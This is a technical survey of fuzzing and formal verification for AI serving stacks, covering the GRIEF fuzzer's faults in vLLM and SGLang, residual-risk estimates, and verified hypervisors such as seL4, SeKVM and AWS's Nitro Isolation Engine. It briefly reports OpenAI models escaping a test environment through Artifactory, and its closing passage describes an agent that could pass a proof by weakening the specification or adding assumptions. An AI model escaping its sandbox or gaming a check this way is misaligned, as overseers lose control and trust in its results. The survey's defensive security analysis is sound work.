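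For a hypervisor, the input is a series of device operations from a guest, such as writing to a register, filling shared memory or signalling that a request is ready. Their order and timing matter too. Suppose a guest asks the hypervisor to copy 4,096 bytes and puts that length in shared memory. The hypervisor reads the length, finds it acceptable, then reads it again when it starts the copy. If the guest changes the length to 65,536 between the two reads, the hypervisor copies far too much. A fuzzer finds this mistake only if it can change the memory at that point.

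A hypervisor crash may also take down the fuzzer, so testers can run both inside another virtual machine and restore a snapshot after each input. Firecracker is easier to fuzz because it has few devices, which leaves fewer operations to combine. For a driver inside a confidential virtual machine, the fuzzer should instead act as a hostile host that returns bad values. It should also vary when interrupts arrive, because the Heckler attacks used well-timed interrupts.

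### Why crashes are a poor oracle for inference servers

In the study of 929 inference-engine bugs by Liu and colleagues, 65% of the symptoms were crashes. Wrong output made up 13%, features that did not work 11%, abnormal speed or memory use 6%, hangs 4% and silent internal errors 1%. Many of the crashes happened during installation or model conversion. Of the 664 symptoms that occurred while engines were starting up or serving requests, 363 were crashes, so a fuzzer that looked only for crashes would have missed the other 45%. The real share of quiet failures is probably higher, because people are more likely to report a crash than a plausible wrong answer.

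Liu and colleagues also examined how people recognised wrong text in 102 of these cases. The most common sign was garbled characters (36%), followed by meaningless text (20%). In 17% of cases, the engine gave different answers in different settings even though the user had switched off all randomness. The remaining signs were odd lengths and repetition. A program can easily check for garbled or repeated characters, but a fluent answer with one wrong number would pass those checks. To catch it, the fuzzer would need to compare the answer with one from another run.

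### How GRIEF tests an inference server

*Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, May 2026) describes GRIEF, a fuzzer built around such comparisons. GRIEF looks for faults that appear only when requests overlap. The assumed attacker is an ordinary customer who sends valid requests and cannot see the server's state or choose a victim.

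GRIEF's input is a request trace, a list of events with times. A very short one might look like this.

| Time | Event | Prompt family |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | Send request 1 | A |
| 5 ms | Send request 2 | B |
| 20 ms | Cancel request 2 | |
| 25 ms | Send request 3 | A |

Requests in the same prompt family contain identical text, so requests 1 and 3 should get the same reply if the server always picks the most likely token. GRIEF generates the prompts itself. Prompts of the same shape share an opening, which lets the server reuse cached values, but each family has its own ending.

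There are three kinds of mutation.

- Timing mutations move events. If request 2 starts at 0 ms, the server may put it in the same batch as request 1.
- Event mutations add, remove or change events. For example, the customer might disconnect instead of cancelling.
- Splicing mutations join parts of different traces. GRIEF then corrects the times, renames the requests and removes any cancellation whose request has gone.

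GRIEF guides this search with response times, request outcomes, memory use and cache events. Branch coverage would be less useful, because a scheduler runs much the same code whichever requests overlap. One form of splicing uses the feedback directly by aligning two traces so that the part of one that fills the cache coincides with the busiest part of the other.

After each trace, GRIEF runs lightweight behavioural checks for timeouts, stalls, damaged output and unreleased server memory. It then replays any suspicious trace under controlled conditions. A structural check can also track individual KV cache blocks, for instance to detect whether two customised versions of a model have wrongly shared one. GRIEF reports a structural fault only if it recurs in at least two-thirds of the replays.

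### Telling a fault from rounding

Two correct runs can produce different text from the same prompt. Computers round the results of arithmetic, and running the prompt in a different batch can change the order of the additions and therefore the rounding. If two tokens are almost equally likely, this can change which one ranks higher, and the rest of the reply may then differ considerably.

Let *y* be the tokens of the original reply and *y*′ those of the replay. GRIEF finds the first position *p* where they differ. With *L*ₚ as the replay's log-probabilities at that position, it calculates

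Δ = *L*ₚ(*y*′ₚ) − *L*ₚ(*y*ₚ).

It classifies a mismatch as rounding error if the original token is among the replay's *N* most likely tokens and Δ is below a tolerance *ε* (for example, *N* = 5 and *ε* = 0.5). Otherwise it reports a fault.

| Replay's token | Original token | Δ | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| "so", probability 0.41 | "thus", probability 0.39 | 0.05 | Rounding |
| "Paris", probability 0.95 | "Rome", probability 0.0001 | 9.16 | Fault |

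In the first row, either word was a natural choice. In the second row, a correct server would almost never have produced "Rome", so something probably disturbed the original run.

Zhao and colleagues call the rule conservative, and it can miss real faults. If the same fault damages both runs in the same way, there is no difference to examine. The rule also looks only at the first difference, which may be harmless. In one of the paper's examples of a damaged answer, the correct and wrong replies first differ where one has "times" and the other has "multiplied", before the arithmetic mistake. If those two words were almost tied, the rule would dismiss the case.

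### What GRIEF found

Zhao and colleagues fuzzed vLLM and SGLang for eight hours each, using a model with only half a billion parameters so that tests ran quickly.

| Type of failure | vLLM | SGLang | Total | Confirmed by developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged state or broken isolation | 5 | 2 | 7 | 7 |
| Abnormal performance | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Crash or hang | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Sum | 8 | 5 | 13 | 10 |

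The paper reports 15 potential vulnerabilities, but its table lists 13, and a caption in the University of Maryland's *New Tool Reveals Hidden Security Risks in AI Systems* gives 16. The safer figure is the 10 confirmed cases, two of which have CVE numbers.

The most worrying failure changed other customers' answers. The researchers gave a larger model, Qwen3-8B, school arithmetic problems under three conditions: alone, alongside a normal request, and alongside a request designed to trigger the fault. One problem required adding 24, 48 and 15 baby outfits. The model answered 87 in all ten trials when it ran alone. When the triggering request ran beside it, the model left out the first 24 and answered 63 in all ten trials, and the server reported no error.

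In another problem, the model worked out the right answer, 20, then kept rechecking it until its reply was cut off. The scoring program took the last number in the reply, 40, as the answer, so the scoring was partly responsible for that failure. The paper's introduction to these faults also describes a wrong value copied from another customer's request. The detailed experiment doesn't support that, because three unrelated triggering texts produced exactly the same wrong replies. An attacker could spoil an answer but could not choose its content or read anyone's prompt.

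GCVE (2026), a public vulnerability database, marks the flaw behind these wrong answers, CVE-2026-7141, as disputed and notes that a proposed patch did not fix it. Tenable's *CVE-2026-7141* quotes a third party who thinks that vLLM may only have grouped the requests differently, which is normal and changes the shape of the model's input. The published experiments don't rule this out. Identical wrong replies to three different triggers would fit a rounding effect from the regrouping as well as a damaged cache. The normal request in the control test left the answers unchanged, but it may have led to a different grouping. However, developers confirmed all seven faults of this type. A large Δ at the first differing word would be strong evidence against rounding. Under either explanation, a stranger's request determined whether the customer got the right answer.

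The performance results are clearer. Eight simulated customers sent requests to vLLM, and in the baseline phase 3,618 requests finished, with a median wait of 12.1 milliseconds for the first token. A single attacker then sent the same valid request repeatedly, one at a time. In 47 minutes, only 16 of the customers' requests received a first token, after a median wait of 18.8 seconds. The customers then received nothing until the attacker stopped, after which the median wait returned to 12.2 milliseconds.

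A trace showed that the operating system kept pausing the process that drives vLLM's engine, while the GPU sat idle between tasks. This differs from an ordinary queue behind a slow request, and a fairer scheduler inside the engine wouldn't help because it can't run while the engine is paused. The researchers withheld the exact request but call it "multi-completion", so a low cap on the number of replies per request would be a sensible precaution.

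GRIEF found the SGLang crash in about two minutes. The crash involved LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights that customise a shared model. The trace had 53 events and combined a nearly full cache, prompts of very different lengths, simultaneous requests for the plain model and two adapters, and six requests for one adapter within a few milliseconds. SGLang handled each condition alone, but the combination caused its list of active adapters to differ from the adapters it had loaded. The server kept answering for a while before it crashed, so the logs from just before the crash looked normal. Replaying the saved trace crashes a fresh server in about ten seconds.

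SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-54234* describes a series of generation and cancellation requests that crashes vLLM by making it use −1 as a token number.

These are early results from two engines, mostly with a tiny model on one GPU. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025) cites earlier work that recommends at least 24 hours of fuzzing, three times as long as these campaigns. Finding this many faults so quickly suggests that more remain. The results don't show how often such faults affect commercial services, which may limit request rates or run customers on separate servers.

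### What a clean campaign proves

Suppose a fuzzer has tried 100 million inputs without a failure. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, borrowed a way to interpret this from ecology, where researchers estimate how many species they haven't yet seen. If a survey keeps turning up species that appear only once, there are probably many more to find. For a fuzzer, a "species" can be a path through the program. With *f*₁ as the number of behaviours seen exactly once and *n* as the number of inputs, the Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next input shows something new is

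*U* ≈ *f*₁ / *n*.

If five behaviours have appeared exactly once, *U* is 5/100,000,000, or 5 × 10⁻⁸. A failure nobody has seen would count as a new behaviour, so the chance that the next input reveals such a failure should be no higher than *U*. This value of *U* means one new behaviour for every 20 million inputs on average, or about one every 67 minutes at 5,000 inputs per second.

Böhme tried this on libjpeg-turbo, a widely used image decoder. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had appeared only once. Dividing by the number of inputs gives an estimate of 7 × 10⁻⁶. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, only 95 paths had appeared once, and the estimate was about nine times lower. A full week of fuzzing reached 5,392 of an estimated 5,408 paths and produced no crash. The estimate helps a tester decide whether another day of fuzzing is worthwhile.

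But the formula assumes that the fuzzer draws every input in the same way, whereas a coverage-guided fuzzer changes its seeds during the campaign. A new seed may bring it much closer to a fault, so the chance of finding that fault can rise over time. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) found in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* that the usual estimates of residual risk are therefore substantially too low for such fuzzers. A tester might have to run a campaign orders of magnitude longer to bring the risk down to the estimated level.

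The estimate can also be too high. If each line of code counts as a separate behaviour, one input that enters an unexplored part of the program may add a thousand lines seen only once. In an example from *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025), this raises the estimate after 100 inputs to 10.21, which cannot be a probability. Lee and Böhme instead count the inputs that reach at least one such line. Three of the 100 do, so their estimate is 0.03. On real programs, their method had a fifth of the usual error. It still assumes a fixed way of drawing inputs, but it also did better than the old formula in their greybox tests.

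Even a perfect estimate would describe only the inputs that the fuzzer can generate from its seeds and mutations, a limit Böhme notes for his own claims. An attacker reads the code and writes an input that breaks it, rather than drawing inputs at random. For example, a safetensors header with a shape of 2³² by 2³² has a size that wraps round to zero. Even if a fuzzer always wrote two ten-digit numbers in the right place, its chance of picking that pair would be about 10⁻²⁰ per input, so it could run for years without trying it. An attacker who noticed the unchecked multiplication could write that header on the first attempt. The figure of 5 × 10⁻⁸ is therefore almost no guide to how likely a deliberate attack is to succeed.

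The oracle, the check that decides whether a test has failed, also limits what fuzzing can show. Böhme (2018), in *Assurance in Software Testing*, points out that statistical guarantees cover only the kinds of failure that the test can recognise. A campaign that watches for memory errors can find nothing even if the server lets one user empty another's basket. A clean result also applies only to the version and settings tested. If an operator later turns on LoRA adapters, that changes what an attacker can reach. Only a proof can cover every input, and it still depends on someone specifying the right property.

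### AI models as bug finders

A language model can help describe valid inputs for a fuzzer, a task that used to need an expert. Wang and colleagues use one to infer the type, position and permitted values of each field from sample messages. Their fuzzer then changes whole fields instead of random bits, so more of its messages get past the server's first checks. A wrong guess by the model wastes some time but does little other harm, because the fuzzer reports a problem only when the program fails.

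Models also find flaws by reading code and experimenting, as an attacker would. Akamai used this approach defensively in its AI-assisted review of MCP servers, and OpenAI's models used it as attackers when they escaped their test environment through Artifactory. These cases are good evidence that models find real flaws, but weaker evidence that they find flaws years of fuzzing have missed, because neither the MCP servers nor Artifactory is a standard fuzzing target like libjpeg-turbo.

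AI models make a fuzzing campaign that finds no bugs less reassuring. The campaign's statistics don't account for an attacker who studies the code. Such attackers used to be scarce because the work took skill and time, but a model makes it easier and faster for anyone. vLLM and SGLang are open source, so an attacker can practise on a private copy without sending any requests to the victim.

Defenders have some advantages because they know their own settings, can add oracles inside the server and can test a new version before customers use it. They can also keep every trace that caused a failure and replay it after each update. But they have to install fixes quickly, as the early attempts to exploit LMDeploy showed. Zhao and colleagues therefore plan to withhold the traces that trigger the faults they found until disclosure is complete, while releasing the fuzzer itself.

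## Formal verification of the boundary

Formal verification means writing down exactly what a program must do and proving that the program, or a model of it, does so in every case. A proof that the loader handles every safetensors header correctly would cover the header whose size wraps round to zero, which a fuzzer could run for years without trying. A proof assistant, such as Isabelle/HOL, Rocq (formerly Coq) or Lean, accepts a proof only if each step follows by the rules of logic.

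Formal verification takes much more work than fuzzing, so it makes most sense for small programs that a lot depends on. The hypervisor is an obvious candidate because it protects the virtual machines on a computer from one another.

### Two virtual machines and one page of memory

A hypervisor divides memory into pages, often of 4,096 bytes, and keeps a table for each virtual machine listing the pages that machine can use. Suppose a hypervisor runs two virtual machines, VM 1 and VM 2, and has one operation, assign(*v*, *p*), which gives page *p* to virtual machine *v*. Let *T*₁ be the set of pages in VM 1's table and *T*₂ the set in VM 2's.

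The specification is that no private page has two owners:

*T*₁ ∩ *T*₂ = ∅.

This is an invariant, a condition that must hold at the start and after every operation. The implementation has two steps.

1. If *p* is already in *T*₁ or *T*₂, return an error and change nothing.
2. Otherwise, add *p* to *T*ᵥ.

The proof works by induction. Both tables are empty at the start, so the invariant holds. Now suppose it holds just before a call to assign(1, *p*). If step 1 returns an error, nothing changes. Otherwise, the pages in both tables after the call are

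(*T*₁ ∪ {*p*}) ∩ *T*₂ = (*T*₁ ∩ *T*₂) ∪ ({*p*} ∩ *T*₂) = ∅.

*T*₁ ∩ *T*₂ is empty because the invariant held before the call, and {*p*} ∩ *T*₂ is empty because step 1 checked that *p* was not in *T*₂. The same argument works for VM 2, so the invariant holds after any number of calls in any order.

If a programmer leaves out step 1, the proof can't be completed because nothing guarantees that {*p*} ∩ *T*₂ is empty. The omission also allows a real attack. If VM 2 owns page 7 and somebody calls assign(1, 7), both tables contain page 7, and VM 1 can read and change VM 2's data.

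The proof also assumes that the processor keeps each virtual machine to the pages in its table, that the compiler translates the code correctly, and that the calls run one at a time. If two processor cores run assign(1, 9) and assign(2, 9) together, both can pass step 1 before either reaches step 2. A lock prevents this, but the proof then depends on the lock being correct too.

### Noninterference

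Data can leak even when the invariant holds. Suppose the hypervisor also has an operation that releases a page from its owner. VM 2 writes a salary to page 7 and releases the page, and the hypervisor then assigns it to VM 1. Page 7 never had two owners at once, but VM 1 can read the salary.

Noninterference rules out such leaks without anyone having to list them. Take VM 1 as the observer. Two states of the whole computer, *s* and *t*, look the same to VM 1 (written *s* ~ *t*) if everything VM 1 can see is identical in both, including its own pages, its registers and the replies to its requests. Noninterference requires that, for every permitted step *a*,

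if *s* ~ *t*, then *a*(*s*) ~ *a*(*t*).

Let states *s* and *t* differ only in the salary on page 7, which is 50,000 in *s* and 60,000 in *t*. The states look the same to VM 1 while VM 2 owns the page, and still do after VM 2 releases it. But once the hypervisor assigns the page to VM 1, VM 1 sees 50,000 in one case and 60,000 in the other, so the assign operation breaks the property. The hypervisor can prevent this by filling the page with zeros before assigning it. If every step has the property, so does every sequence of steps.

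A program can also leak a secret without copying it. Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation* gives the example of a program that tests a private register and sets a public one to 1 depending on the result. Anyone who sees the public register can infer something about the private one. Integrity, the counterpart of confidentiality, requires that VM 2's behaviour not affect VM 1's private data.

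Taken strictly, noninterference forbids too much. For example, if VM 1 can request page 7 by number, an error reveals that the page already has an owner. The designer can either stop virtual machines from choosing pages or make ownership public, a deliberate exception called declassification. AI agents need so many exceptions that Costa and colleagues decided against requiring noninterference in FIDES. Virtual machines normally interact little, so a hypervisor can follow the strict rule much more closely. Each exception in a noninterference theorem still permits a leak, so anyone relying on the theorem should read them.

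### seL4 and SeKVM

The survey *Formalization of security* (2026) lists several projects that treat the security of a whole system as noninterference, among them seL4, a small operating-system kernel. According to Amazon Science, seL4 was the first demonstration that a realistic operating system could be verified. *A Secure and Formally Verified Linux KVM Hypervisor* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021) reports that the work took ten person-years for 9,000 lines of code.

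seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists conditions that the project has not proved. The hardware must work as advertised, and the kernel must manage the processor's caches correctly, including the one that stores recent address translations. The proof begins once the kernel is in memory in a consistent state, which leaves out about 1,200 lines of start-up code. Start-up is hard to verify because the kernel has to create the conditions that the rest of the proof relies on. *Theory of Multi Core Hypervisor Verification* describes an earlier project that ended in 2010 with difficult parts of a commercial hypervisor verified, but without a complete theory of why the whole system would be correct. The kernel had to set up its own call stack and memory map, for instance, and the hardware did not guarantee what the verification tools assumed about them.

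KVM, the hypervisor in Linux, is far too large to verify in the same way. Together with Linux it has more than 2 million lines of code, which would take over 2,000 person-years at seL4's rate. Li and colleagues therefore divided it into two parts. A core of 3,800 lines controls each virtual machine's memory and runs with more privileges than everything else. The rest of KVM, including Linux itself, can affect a virtual machine only through the core. The researchers proved that the core protects the virtual machines even if the rest is hostile. The result, SeKVM, took two person-years and runs real workloads with a modest loss of speed.

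Li and colleagues give an example of a leak that a proof can miss. A faulty function maps a virtual machine's page to the wrong physical page, then immediately corrects the entry. It holds a lock throughout, so no other part of the core reads the wrong entry, and the final table is right. Earlier proof methods would have accepted this function as equivalent to a correct one. But the processor's memory hardware reads the table without waiting for the lock, so a virtual machine running on a second processor core could read another customer's page before the correction. Li and colleagues' method records every intermediate write to shared data, so the proof fails for the faulty function.

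Most of the bugs they found in their own first version appeared only when they tried to prove noninterference. The code matched its specification, but the specification was insecure, as in the example of the unwiped page, so comparing the two would never have revealed these bugs.

SeKVM also needs exceptions to strict noninterference. A virtual machine may send encrypted data through a network card that the untrusted part controls, which strict noninterference would count as a leak. The proof therefore replaces the encrypted data with a stream of numbers that does not depend on other virtual machines. This is reasonable if the encryption is sound, but the proof does not show that it is for whatever software the customer runs.

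### The Nitro Isolation Engine

Amazon Web Services (AWS) has put a proof of this kind into commercial use. *Nitro Isolation Engine* (Mulligan, 2025) announced a small Rust program that runs beneath the Nitro Hypervisor on machines with AWS's Graviton5 processor. The program controls the tables that determine which memory each virtual machine can reach, the real counterparts of *T*₁ and *T*₂. AWS designed it for verification from the start, whereas Li and colleagues had to retrofit KVM.

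Since 2017, the Nitro Hypervisor had enforced isolation itself, alongside device drivers and business logic. It still decides which virtual machines to create, move and schedule, but no longer has the privileges to access their contents. For any operation that affects a customer's memory, registers or devices, it sends a request to the Isolation Engine, which checks the request before acting. This design is close to Anderson's reference monitor. Saidi's *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* describes the engine as the only component that mediates access to customer data.

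The proof connects three descriptions of the engine.

1. The code uses a restricted part of Rust, called μRust, whose meaning AWS has defined in Isabelle/HOL. The restriction excludes advanced features that would make proofs harder.
2. Each operation has a contract that states what must be true before it runs and what will be true afterwards. AWS proves that the operation always finishes, meets its contract and never causes a memory or runtime error.
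3. A simpler specification treats each operation as a single step. AWS proves that it agrees with the contracts, then proves confidentiality and integrity for it.

For example, a virtual processor might send the engine a request to turn it on, although it must already be on to send one. The contract requires the engine to return the error AlreadyOn and leave everything else unchanged. The second requirement matters as much for security as the first, because an operation that returned the right error but also altered another customer's page would break the contract.

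The models and proofs totaled about 260,000 lines in December 2025 and 330,000 by the engine's release in 2026. Amazon Science compares their scale to that of seL4. For confidentiality, AWS proved a form of noninterference that allows approved releases of information.

Claims about how much of the engine has been verified have changed. Mulligan wrote in 2025 that the engine behaves as specified "for all operations", while Saidi limits the verification to the operations that start, run and stop a virtual machine. Chong, Dockins and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed list, which includes core virtual-machine management, power management, various utility operations and part of the handling of memory faults. Verification of how the engine manages PCI devices and the virtual interrupt controller is still to come. Their narrower list is the safest to rely on.

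### What the Nitro proof assumes

Saidi lists the correctness of the Rust compiler and the hardware as assumptions, so a compiler bug could break the isolation even though the source code is correct. Concurrency depends on several proofs being compatible, because AWS verified the engine's locks with two other tools, Iris and Verus. If the main proof assumed more about a lock than those tools established, the system could be unsafe even though each proof was valid.

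AWS deals with timing attacks through a design rule rather than a proof. *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels* explains that different customers' virtual machines never share the first two levels of processor cache or run threads on the same core at the same time. This prevents attacks that depend on sharing those caches or a core, but it doesn't cover other shared resources, such as the memory bus.

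The proof does not yet cover AI accelerators. Graviton5 is a general-purpose processor, and the engine's first instance types, M9g and M9gd, are ordinary servers. GPUs connect as PCI devices, and Chong and colleagues list PCI devices as future work. AWS makes broader claims. AWSInsider (2024) quoted the company as saying that Nitro's protection applied to its GPU machines and its own AI chips, Inferentia and Trainium. Wilson (2026) says in *Overview of the AWS Nitro System* that confidentiality holds across AI accelerators "by design". These claims rest on the older Nitro design, which the security firm NCC Group reviewed in 2023, and not on the Isabelle proof.

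The developer of the summarising assistant could put the tool server and the data store on verified machines, but the proof would not cover a large model running on GPUs. Outsiders cannot yet check much of the result themselves. AWS has published its general proof tools and plans to let third parties inspect the engine's source code and proofs.

### VeriSMo inside a confidential virtual machine

A verified engine that AWS installs gives little assurance to a hospital that distrusts AWS. The hospital needs attestation to check which software protects its data, and it may treat the hypervisor itself as hostile. *VeriSMo* (Zhou, Anjali et al., 2024) presents a verified module for that situation. The module runs inside a confidential virtual machine on AMD hardware, with higher privilege than the customer's operating system. It manages the machine's private memory, measures the software and keeps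 encryption keys that even the customer's operating system cannot read.

Establishing who owns a page is harder here. AMD's hardware records an owner for each page, but the hypervisor can change which page it supplies, and the virtual machine has to accept each new page with a special instruction. The hypervisor can also interrupt VeriSMo between any two instructions. The proof therefore has two parts. The first shows that, in a model of the hardware and the hostile hypervisor, every step keeps the virtual machine's data safe if VeriSMo obeys certain rules when it changes the page tables or accepts memory. The second shows that VeriSMo's code always obeys those rules.

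During this work, the researchers found a subtle requirement for confidentiality that AMD had overlooked in its own module of the same kind. Someone reading the code might also have found it, but the researchers could not complete the proof without addressing it.

The proof also limits where VeriSMo can run. It relies on an AMD feature that stops the hypervisor from injecting arbitrary interrupts, which is how the Heckler attacks work. Mainstream Linux did not support that feature at the time, so the researchers used Microsoft's Hyper-V and modified the customer's Linux. The threat model excludes physical attacks and denial of service, so the proof does not cover an interposer on the memory bus.

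| System | Verified code | Size of the work | Property proved | Main exclusions or assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | Kernel, 9,000 lines | 10 person-years | Correct behaviour and isolation | Start-up code, cache management, hardware |
| SeKVM | Core of KVM, 3,800 lines | 2 person-years | Noninterference between virtual machines and the rest of KVM | Side channels, compiler, hardware model |
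| Nitro Isolation Engine | Small Rust program under a commercial hypervisor | 330,000 lines of models and proofs | Correct behaviour, confidentiality and integrity for core operations | Compiler, hardware, PCI devices, virtual interrupt controller |
| VeriSMo | Rust module inside a confidential virtual machine | Checking takes 6 minutes on 32 cores | Correct behaviour, secure information flow, confidentiality and integrity | Processor, physical attack, denial of service |

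The table is a poor guide to how much work the next proof would take, because the projects measured different things. SeKVM took about half as long per line as seL4, but its researchers built on earlier tools and their own previous work. VeriSMo's six minutes is the time a computer takes to check the proof, not the time people spent writing it. A short check is still useful because developers can rerun it after every code change.

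### Parsers and permission checks

Proving a hypervisor correct does not stop a server from misreading a file or letting one user delete another's draft. Verified parsers and authorisation engines suit these boundaries better and require far less proof effort from the developer.

EverParse, from Microsoft Research, generates parsers for binary formats. From a developer's description of the format, including rules such as "this length must equal that field times four", it produces C code and a proof that the code accepts only inputs that match the description and never reads outside them. EverParse rejects descriptions whose arithmetic could overflow, so a developer could not leave the 2³² by 2³² multiplication unchecked. The code also reads each byte at most once, so a guest cannot exploit the hypervisor by changing a length in shared memory between the hypervisor's check and its copy. Swamy,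 Ramananandro and colleagues reported in 2022 that Hyper-V uses such parsers for network messages from its guests.

Dahlgren and colleagues suggest replacing the JSON in the safetensors header with a binary layout, which would make the format well suited to EverParse. The developer would still have to write the right rules. If the format description didn't compare a tensor's shape with its size, the generated parser would accept a mismatch.

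Cedar, an open-source language from AWS, handles permissions. A policy either permits or forbids certain people to do certain things to certain objects. Cedar allows a request *q* only if

(some permit policy matches *q*) ∧ (no forbid policy matches *q*).

A tool server could use Cedar, AWS's authorization policy language, with one policy that permits Ana to delete files in the drafts folder and another that forbids anyone to delete payroll files. The payroll policy would still apply however many permit policies other staff added later, because a forbid policy always overrides permit policies. AWS wrote a model of Cedar in Lean and proved that this rule and others hold for the model. Customers use a separate engine written in Rust, which has not been fully verified, so AWS compares its answers with the model's on millions of random policies and requests. Disselkoen and colleagues reported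 in 2024 that they had found four bugs through the proofs and 21 more through random testing.

Such an engine can still make wrong decisions if it receives wrong information. If Docker's credential proxy had given a verified engine the kit supplier's list of domains, the key would still have gone to the wrong place.

### The parts of an AI service that lack a proof

A proof that a hypervisor isolates virtual machines often does not cover the boundary between an inference server's customers. If one virtual machine runs vLLM for 200 customers, one of them could still run a timing attack on the shared KV cache, and a scheduling fault could still corrupt a customer's answer. The operator can give each customer a separate virtual machine and accelerator, but this loses most of the savings from sharing. Alternatively, someone could verify the part of vLLM that decides which requests may share a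 cache block. This would be a much smaller task than verifying the whole server, but the code changes quickly, so the proof would need frequent updates.

Accelerators are harder to verify. Even after AWS verifies PCI device management, the proof would at most establish which virtual machine controls a GPU, not that the GPU's firmware wipes the previous customer's data or that the driver handles a hostile reply safely. The firmware and drivers are large and often closed-source, which is also an obstacle to Guillotine's plan for a verified hypervisor.

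No one has a formal specification for what the model should do. A programmer can state exactly which files a caller of delete_file may delete, but nobody can write a condition for "summarise this page faithfully" that every good summary meets and every bad one fails.

But a boundary proof can do without a specification of the model if it allows for anything the model might write. Let *Y* be the set of all possible texts, and let *E*(*y*, *u*) be the set of files that the tool server deletes when the model outputs *y* on behalf of user *u*. The useful theorem is

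for every *y* in *Y*, *E*(*y*, *u*) ⊆ *D*(*u*),

where *D*(*u*) is the set of files that *u* may delete. This holds for a confused model and for a malicious one, so retraining the model does not invalidate the proof. It doesn't stop the model from deleting the wrong one of Ana's own drafts.

### Proofs written by AI agents

The effort of proof has been the main reason to keep verified programs small, and AI agents may be changing that. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) verified xv6, a small Unix-like teaching system, in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*. Claude Code wrote the proofs and intermediate specifications. The kernel has 6,657 lines of C and assembly, and the proof has about 1.6 million lines of Rocq, or 240 for every line of the kernel. The work, including the general framework, took 102 days. By comparison, Li and colleagues report that CertiKOS, a verified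 system of 6,500 lines, took three person-years.

The proof also avoids some assumptions that the earlier projects made. It applies to the compiled program, so it doesn't rely on the compiler being correct. It starts from the first instruction after power-on and covers several cores, interrupts, disk transfers and power failures. While working on the proof, Kaashoek and Zeldovich found 11 bugs in xv6, some of which would crash the kernel.

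Under their main theorem, if a user types "echo hello world", the system can display only "hello world" or one of a list of errors. For that to hold, the kernel has to manage memory, files and processes correctly. A system that never displayed anything would also satisfy the theorem, but the researchers ruled that out by running xv6 and typing the command. They did not prove noninterference, so one process might still learn another's secrets. The proof therefore does not replace SeKVM's, although it covers more of the machine.

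The speed-up is real but hard to generalise from. It comes from one project by two operating systems experts, one of whom, Kaashoek, helped write xv6. They designed the overall method and were closely involved in the intermediate layers. Their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as the paper. A less experienced team might have ended up with a million lines of proof about the wrong property. xv6 is also tiny compared with Linux or a GPU driver.

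Nobody has to read the 1.6 million lines, because Rocq checks them. A person still has to check several things that Rocq cannot judge.

- The theorem has to express what users need, including in the definitions it relies on.
- The unproved assumptions have to be acceptable. An agent could close a difficult proof by adding the missing fact as an assumption, though Rocq can list every assumption that a theorem uses.
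- The model of the machine has to match the real one. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found a bug in the official RISC-V model, and RISC-V permits chips to reorder memory accesses more freely than their model does.
- The proof checker has to be sound. They have since moved the whole development from Rocq to Lean, which makes it less likely that an error in one checker hides a false proof.
- The program in use has to be the one in the theorem. This is easy for xv6 because the theorem concerns exact bytes, so an operator can compare hashes.

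The theorem needs the most care when an agent can edit both the specification and the proof. Suppose the programmer forgot step 1 of assign, so the agent cannot prove that no page has two owners. The agent could change the specification to "no page has three owners", which is always true with only two virtual machines. The proof assistant would accept the proof, and VM 1 could still read page 7.
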